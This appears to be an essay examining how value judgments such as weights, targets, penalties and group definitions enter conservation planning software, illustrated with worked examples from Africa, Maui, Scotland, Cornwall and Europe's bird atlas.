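The first version of the proposal, which Silvestro and colleagues posted in November 2025, had no separate scores for different groups. The revision of August 2026 addresses what they call "elite capture", the risk that the loudest or most easily reached people dominate the result. One remedy is to give each group a weight, with higher weights for vulnerable or displaced groups. They prefer another, which is to choose the plan that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. An invented example shows the difference:

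| Plan | Farmers | Fishers | Herders | Average | Least satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 4 |

With equal weights, the program chooses plan X, which ruins the herders. It switches to plan Y once the herders' weight exceeds about 2.3 times that of each other group, and somebody would have to justify that number. The worst-off rule selects Y without any weights. Silvestro and colleagues argue that an average can hide a deep conflict behind one score or produce a compromise that suits nobody. They describe combining such preferences as a problem of social choice, and they would use the rule to produce several acceptable plans for people to discuss.

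The worst-off rule still depends on how planners group people. If they combine farmers and herders as land users and average their scores, the least satisfied group scores 5 under plan X and 4.5 under plan Y, so the rule picks X. The rule also assumes that a 4 from herders means the same as a 4 from fishers. The rule seems fairer than an average when people's livelihoods are at stake, but it moves the main judgment from the weights to the list of groups, which few people would think to question.

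Before consulting real communities, Silvestro and colleagues would test the system on simulated ones, with language models playing local officials or community representatives. Developers could then learn which form of feedback works best, how much of it the system needs and what happens when the answers conflict. The researchers insist that this can never replace real consultation, partly because the text used to train language models contains little Indigenous knowledge. They are right to set that limit, but the tests could still influence the real consultation. For example, if simulated villagers give the most usable answers when they rank finished plans, developers may ask real villagers only to rank finished plans.

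The proposal is a design with no field results. Marburg University's *New Approaches to Nature Conservation in Africa* (2026) describes a three-year project, begun in April 2026, that will bring researchers and communities living alongside wildlife together in citizens' assemblies. The project helps fund Silvestro's group, which cites it as an example of the workshops and surveys that a real test would need.

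### Turning a sentence into patrols

A manager may want to guide a tool with a written sentence instead of a survey. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) built a system for this and tested it on a simulated national park with 400 areas and enough rangers to patrol 100 each week. The areas were divided equally among four kinds, which combined many or few animals with easy or difficult access. Each area was either secure or at risk from poachers.

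The system begins with an existing reward, which gives 0.9 points for a secure area and 0.1 for one at risk. A manager writes a preference, such as favouring areas with many animals. A language model converts this preference into bonuses for patrolling certain kinds of area, and a standard program works out the patrols. The system then reports how the original score and the share of patrols in the favoured areas changed, and the language model adjusts the bonuses for another round.

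The original reward already contains a value judgment, because a secure area earns 0.9 whether it holds many animals or few. When the program looks one week ahead, patrolling an at-risk area gains 0.52 points if the area is easy to reach and has few animals, but only 0.44 if it is hard to reach and has many. The program would therefore patrol the area with few animals first. A bonus of more than 0.08 for areas with many animals reverses the order, and the language model sets the size of that bonus.

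Xiong and Tambe see an advantage in not requiring managers to set a weight between the original goal and their own preference. They prove that the system reaches a plan in which neither goal can improve without harming the other, under certain assumptions, including that the language model's suggestions point in roughly the right direction. However, many plans meet that description, and the choice among them still depends on a weight that nobody has written down.

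In a parallel test with simulated health calls to 800 mothers, a mild request greatly changed who received calls. Half the mothers had low incomes, but the original policy gave them only 22% of the calls. The example request was to prefer certain mothers "slightly". When the system favoured those with low incomes, their share rose to 75%. The instructions to the language model also mentioned a 50% target that was not in the manager's sentence.

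The system prints its bonuses and the resulting changes in both goals. When asked to favour older mothers, it added a bonus of 0.02 for each call to them. In the first round, the original score fell by 63 points out of about 8,570, while older mothers' share of the calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. A manager who reads that output can decide whether the trade-off is acceptable, but a mother who gets fewer calls as a result would need to see the output too.

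## How can the value judgments be brought into the open?

Most proposals for opening up these tools start by having the public or its officials decide what a plan should achieve, while analysts work out how to achieve it. Game and colleagues similarly want to separate preferences from science. People then know where to complain. A resident can write to the minister if she thinks a 30% target is too high, or to the biologist if she thinks the frog map is wrong.

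Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the two jobs separate so neatly.

### Which mistakes are worse?

The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments even in ordinary scientific work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

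Biologists face the same question when they survey a marsh that a developer wants to drain. Suppose a rare frog lives there and each visit has a 60% chance of finding it. Three visits will miss it about 6% of the time, and five visits about 1%. Whether three visits are enough to call the marsh frog-free depends on how much worse it is to drain a marsh with frogs than to spare one without.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others act on those probabilities. The same evidence about a batch of vaccine might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children, so no single standard determines when evidence is strong enough. A biologist who follows this advice reports a 6% chance of having missed the frogs, without concluding that they are absent. Planning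 programs can often use such numbers directly, by counting a parcel with a 30% chance of holding a species as 0.3 of a parcel.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the claim that this probability is the right one. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates the point with laboratory studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in animals. Judgments about error enter when scientists choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results, so the probability an official receives already reflects them. With a looser standard of statistical significance, for example, a study misses fewer real effects but raises more false alarms. Douglas notes that scientists usually take the standard from custom or from their statistics package, which makes it one more default setting.

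Some philosophers answer that scientists can keep values out of science by hedging their claims until hardly any doubt is left. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, don't think this works. They still recommend hedging in many cases, for the political reason that it turns scientific claims into reasons accessible to the whole public.

Jeffrey's advice works well for the last step of an analysis. A biologist can estimate an owl's chance of survival without deciding whether it is high enough. The advice works less well for the earlier steps, which officials never see. Officials can set the targets and weights, but analysts will still make judgments about error and need to publish those too. Rudner similarly thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about which value judgments they make and which others they might have made.

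### Drawing preferences as curves

The Nature Conservancy used one of the simplest methods to decide where in Africa to start new projects. Its staff believed that a country's priority depended on five things: how distinctive its wildlife was, how much land people had cleared, how fragmented the remaining habitat was, how much of the country was already protected, and how well it was governed. Game asked them to sketch a curve for each factor, showing how priority should change with it. The team then turned the curves into formulas and combined them with costs to estimate the return on each investment.

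Sketching curves can reveal a disagreement that people might miss in a meeting. For example, two hypothetical employees agree that fragmented countries should get lower priority. One draws a straight line from 1 for unbroken habitat down to 0 for habitat that is entirely in fragments. The other keeps the curve at 1 until half the habitat is in fragments and lets it fall after that. A country with half its habitat in fragments scores 0.5 on the first curve and 1 on the second.

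In *A return-on-investment framework to identify conservation priorities in Africa*, Tear, Stratton and colleagues (2014) identified seven regions that deserved further investment, and in one case the results supported new spending. They also wrote that the approach makes the values behind a ranking more transparent.

The curves left out some choices, such as how to measure cost. The study's appendix, *Return-on-investment values for terrestrial, freshwater, and marine conservation efforts for African countries*, lists returns for conservation on land under two measures of cost. Equatorial Guinea's return is more than twice Gabon's if the cost is that of managing protected areas, but only 8% higher if the cost is lost farming. The people who drew the curves worked for an American charity. That is reasonable when a charity spends its own money, but a government that copied the method would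 have to ask its own citizens.

### Mapping what people value

Planners can ask residents to mark the places that matter to them, turn the marks into a map and give that map to Zonation as if it were another species. For example, suppose residents place 100 marks on the four sites with frogs and orchids: 10 each on A and B, 30 on C and 50 on D. The table uses the plain additive rule and ignores cost. Zonation removes the site with the lowest number first.

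| Weight of the residents' map | A | B | C | D | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | D |
| 0.25 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 | A, B or D |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 | A or B |

Residents who marked site D can keep it from going first only if their map has a weight above 0.25, and they don't choose the weight. A mark is also ambiguous, because someone who marks a bay may want it closed to boats or may want to keep fishing there. The mark makes a reserve more likely if it is entered as a feature, but less likely under the proposal by Silvestro's group, which turns marks into penalties. A survey therefore has to ask people what they want to happen at the places they mark.

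*Interactive Marine Spatial Planning* describes how researchers planning tidal turbines around the Mull of Kintyre, in western Scotland, let experts set some weights but not others. The researchers first used existing data to make a map for each interest group. For the turbine map, experts weighted the strength of the current, the depth, the type of seabed and the distance to a port. Adding the groups' maps together would also have required a weight for each group, which the researchers judged "highly political" and beyond what experts could set. They took the separate maps to workshops as a starting point for negotiation, and considered a combined total of little relevance there.

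*Designing coastal conservation to deliver ecosystem and human well-being benefits* used a survey of how important people considered different aspects of well-being to set targets for how much of each the plan should secure. The researchers then ran Marxan with Zones, a version of Marxan that can assign places to different uses. Anyone the survey missed had no influence on the targets. The researchers call the work a demonstration and recommend larger surveys that represent the affected groups more completely.

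### Plotting what compactness costs

Few officials could say whether a boundary penalty should be 0.01 or 0.5. A calibration tutorial for prioritizr replaces that question with one about money. It uses the familiar Australian map of 1,130 parcels, this time with a target of 17% for each vegetation class:

1. Find the cheapest plan that meets the targets.
2. Choose how much extra money could go towards a more compact plan. The tutorial assumes at most four times the cost of the cheapest plan.
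3. For several budgets up to that limit, find the plan with the shortest boundary.
4. Plot cost against boundary length and choose a point on the curve.

The table shows the first four of the nine plans, with costs in millions of Australian dollars. The last column, calculated from the tutorial's figures, shows the extra cost of each step divided by the kilometres of boundary it removes.

| Plan | Cost | Boundary (km) | Cost per km removed |
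|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | 2,906 | – |
| 2 | 530 | 2,298 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 699 | 2,131 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 879 | 2,053 | 2.31 |

An official who sees this price in dollars, rather than as a number without units, can ask whether removing a kilometre of boundary is worth a million dollars. Ecologists still have to explain how a kilometre of boundary affects wildlife.

The tutorial then tries three ways of choosing the plan. Picking the bend in the curve by eye gives plan 3. A formula that scores each plan by its closeness to an ideal one, with equal weights for cost and compactness, gives plan 2. A third method calculates a penalty from the cheapest and the most compact plans and gives another plan.

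The tutorial's developers say it is hard to know which method is best, and suggest that academic users may prefer the formulas because others can reproduce them. A formula makes the choice repeatable, but giving cost and compactness equal weight is still a value judgment. With the tutorial's figures, the formula also picks plan 3 if compactness gets more than about 1.5 times the weight of cost.

### Showing several good plans

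prioritizr can also return a portfolio, a set of near-optimal plans. This gives people something to negotiate over, which is also the purpose of the screening that Chapman's group proposed for the high seas. Planners can also produce alternatives by changing the goal itself.

A study of African elephants brought these judgments into the open by comparing ways to divide donors' money. According to Key Biodiversity Areas, an organization that identifies important sites for wildlife, the researchers tested five objectives, three based on the number of elephants and two on the number of healthy or stable populations. To have as many elephants as possible, donors should give the most to countries such as Zimbabwe (38% of the money) and Gabon (15%). Under the objectives that favour stability, more money goes to small populations that are easier to manage. Anyone can repeat the exercise with the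 University of York's *Elephant Return on Investment (ROI) Tool*, which requires users to choose one of five objectives before it identifies the best sites for a given budget.

Comparing results under different objectives can narrow a dispute, because some findings hold whichever objective people prefer. Serengeti, Selous, Niassa and Gorongosa have recently received some of the largest donations, but they were poor choices under all five objectives. Donors who disagree about what elephant conservation is for could still agree to move money out of these parks, unless they support them for some other reason, such as lions or tourism.

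Planners can compare attitudes to risk in the same way. *Factoring attitudes towards armed conflict risk into selection of protected areas* (Hammill, Tulloch and colleagues, 2016) presents plans for people with different attitudes to placing reserves where war might break out. Ignoring the risk gave the lowest return on investment. Both cautious and bold governments could use that result, because it rules out only plans that ignore the risk.

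### Two years of planning on Maui

The most thorough of these exercises took place on the Hawaiian island of Maui. Fortini, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing at‐risk species recovery planning in an era of rapid ecological change*, describe how researchers and conservation staff chose places to restore 36 rare plants:

1. The team divided the east of the island into 693 units along natural barriers and traditional Hawaiian land divisions, and kept the Hawaiian place names.
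2. An independent group of experts set the number of stable populations that each plant needs, and botanists checked the habitat maps.
3. Managers asked for rules that ordinary programs could not easily combine. For example, the program preferred places where a plant already grows, and tried to keep apart species that might interbreed.
4. The program built 200,000 plans by repeatedly choosing, with some randomness, among the units that helped the most species.
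5. The planning group ranked seven criteria, and the average ranks became weights for scoring the plans.
6. The group reviewed the winning plan, suggested changes and had the data for four plants corrected.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Little land outside native habitat | 0.214 |
| Good habitat for each species | 0.198 |
| Habitat that should survive climate change | 0.176 |
| Little land without fences against grazing animals | 0.114 |
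| Easy access | 0.106 |
| Little land outside conservation areas | 0.102 |
| Compactness | 0.094 |

The chosen plan covered 140 square kilometres, compared with 221 for plans made separately for each plant. In a test on artificial data, the method produced a plan of the same size as prioritizr's but with better habitat.

The table shows, for example, that native habitat counted for a little over twice as much as compactness. But the experts only ranked the criteria, and the team converted the ranks into weights. An expert who ranked native habitat first may have thought it ten times as important as compactness. The Nature Conservancy's scoring scale had the same weakness, but here readers can at least see it, and the team could rescore the same 200,000 plans with other weights.

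The planning group consisted of land managers, botanists, government scientists, academics and staff of private organizations. None of the seven criteria covers how residents use the land. Fortini and colleagues acknowledge that experts' biases can influence the result, and that more than two years of meetings may be too much for many agencies.

### Does openness change decisions?

Disclosure could change decisions, increase trust, or lead to better results for wildlife and people. The evidence for each is thin.

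The Great Barrier Reef case is the best evidence of an effect on decisions, because planners moved boundaries in response to public comments. But the Authority published its reasoning and invited comments in one process, so we can't tell from this case what publication alone would have done. The African investments are a single instance, and the donors might have spent the money there anyway.

Fortini and colleagues, who worked on the project, report that taking part made practitioners more engaged and more willing to support the plan, but they did not measure trust before and after. They also cite research finding that practitioners use results more often when they meet researchers more often. That is evidence for meetings, and it may not apply to publishing a list of weights, which involves much less contact.

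Disclosing value judgments can also lead people to reject a plan. On the island of Réunion, decision-makers turned down a Marxan plan partly because it was complicated and partly because the values built into it conflicted with their own beliefs. Game and colleagues say that in their experience people tend to challenge value judgments once they can see them. If the purpose of disclosure is to let people object before the boundaries are final, rather than to produce agreement, this looks more like a success than a failure.

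None of these projects compared an agency that disclosed its value judgments with a similar one that did not, and none followed its plan long enough to see whether more species survived or fewer residents lost out. Researchers could run a small, cheap test of trust by showing two groups of residents the same map, giving only one group the list of judgments behind it, and asking both whether they would accept the plan.

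### Where disclosure falls short

A planner can publish every setting and still leave readers unable to judge them. *Regional Scale Prioritisation for Key Ecosystem Services, Renewable Energy Production* describes how researchers in Cornwall, in south-west England, used Zonation to rank land for seven groups of benefits, including flood protection. To see how the weights affected the map, they tried 24 values for each group, which took 168 runs. Trying every combination of weights would have taken about 4.6 billion. The 168 runs showed that with a weight above 10 for flood protection, the ranking mostly copies the flood map, but they could not show what happens when several weights change at once.

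Well-organized groups are also more likely to answer surveys. If a fishing federation gets 300 members to mark their favourite waters, and 40 families who gather shellfish hear about the survey late and return 10 forms, the map will mostly show the federation's favourite waters. Planners could correct for this by weighting the groups, but the Scottish researchers refused to set those weights.

Averaging experts' rankings can hide their disagreements. Suppose one of the Maui experts had ranked easy access first out of seven and another had ranked it last. Their average rank would be 4, the same as if both had ranked it fourth, and the published weight would be identical. Publishing each expert's ranking, and the plan it would select, would show the disagreement.

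Voting doesn't always help either. Suppose farmers rank three plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, fishers rank them Y, Z, X, and herders rank them Z, X, Y. Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever plan the planners choose, a majority would rather have a different one. Better data on wildlife would not resolve this, so the groups have to bargain or somebody with authority has to decide.

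Officials may not want the judgments in the open. Game and colleagues have found that decision-makers are reluctant to state the preferences and limits that guide them, and do not support plans that reduce their flexibility or make their actions harder to justify. Although C-Plan kept a record of reasons, governments did not justify the final forest boundaries in public.

Leaving values unstated can help negotiators reach agreement. A logging company and a conservation group may accept the same boundary for different reasons, and their agreement could collapse if both had to sign a statement of how much the forest is worth. This is a reason to let negotiators keep their motives private, but a much weaker reason for an agency to conceal the weights in its optimization program, because residents who were not part of the negotiations have no other way to find out how the plan treated them.

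### An audit of a plan for Europe's birds

*Continental‐wide prioritization of protected areas to address global and habitat‐specific goals* (Xu, Pavón‐Jordán and colleagues, 2026) ranks land in 41 countries for 435 species of breeding birds, using Zonation and a bird atlas with data from 2013 to 2017. Protecting the highest-ranked 30% of the land would cover on average 63% of each species' population and 49% of its range. For each of the main settings, the table covers who chose it, why, and what another choice would do.

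| Setting | Who chose it | Reason given | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the land | Governments, in UN and EU agreements | To halt the loss of wildlife | With 10%, reserves hold 34% of populations |
| Additive benefit rule | The research team | High average coverage | The strictest core-area rule ranks most areas lower, except at the edges of the map |
| Exponent of 0.25 | Zonation's developers | It is the default | Not reported |
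| Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 | The team, using existing conservation categories | To favour threatened birds and those that depend on Europe | Broadly the same map with Red List weights or none |
| Cells of 50 by 50 km | The atlas's organizers | One standard grid for the continent | Needs finer data |
| Numbers of birds, not just presence | The team, which ran both | To find the strongholds of each species | With presence only, the best 10% holds 28% of populations instead of 34%, but 23% of ranges instead of 20% |

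The weights are the most obvious value judgment. A bird species of global concern gets 4. A species in trouble in Europe gets 3 if most of its population lives there and 2 if not, and all others get 1. Xu and colleagues explain the order of the weights but not their sizes, so a reader can't learn why a species of global concern counts as much as four species with a weight of 1. But the plan changed little when they reran it with other weights, so arguing over whether the top weight should be 4 or 5 would probably be a waste of time here.

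The exponent z in Zonation's additive benefit rule deserves more attention than it got. When z is 0.25, taking five percentage points of range from a species with 10% left does about four times as much harm as taking them from one with 50% left. At 0.5, it would do about two and a half times as much harm, and at 1, the same amount. Xu and colleagues tested other rules and other weights but report no test of this number. The default may be sensible, and using it makes studies easier to compare, but the people who picked it were designing general software without Europe's birds in particular in mind.

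Each cell covers 2,500 square kilometres, nearly the size of Luxembourg. Most of Europe's protected areas are smaller than that, as Xu and colleagues point out, so the map can narrow a government's search for reserve sites but is too coarse to choose them. The atlas also records the number of pairs in broad bands, and the team gave every cell in a band the same value, so a cell with 1,100 pairs of a species and one with 9,500 both count as about 3,160.

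Treating all the birds as one list is another choice, which the team tested by planning for six habitats separately. The best 10% of land in the combined plan holds 18% of forest bird populations, compared with 44% for the same area in a plan made only for forest birds. Forest birds live all over Europe, so protecting a particular place helps them less than it helps tundra or coastal species. Whether 18% is acceptable depends on whether the planner wants a high average or similar treatment for each habitat.

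How much land each country would protect depends on whether the 30% target applies to Europe as a whole or to each country. A single ranking for Europe puts more of the protected land in the north and south, which have more species found nowhere else. Xu and colleagues produced both maps and argue for national targets, partly because governments make the decisions and partly because the costs and benefits would be spread more evenly. But they describe no cost layer, so neither map shows what farmers or foresters would lose.

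This plan is more open than most. The article states nearly all its settings, and the team has put its code online. Anyone who doubts the exponent could change it and rerun the ranking, after signing a user agreement with the atlas to get the bird data.
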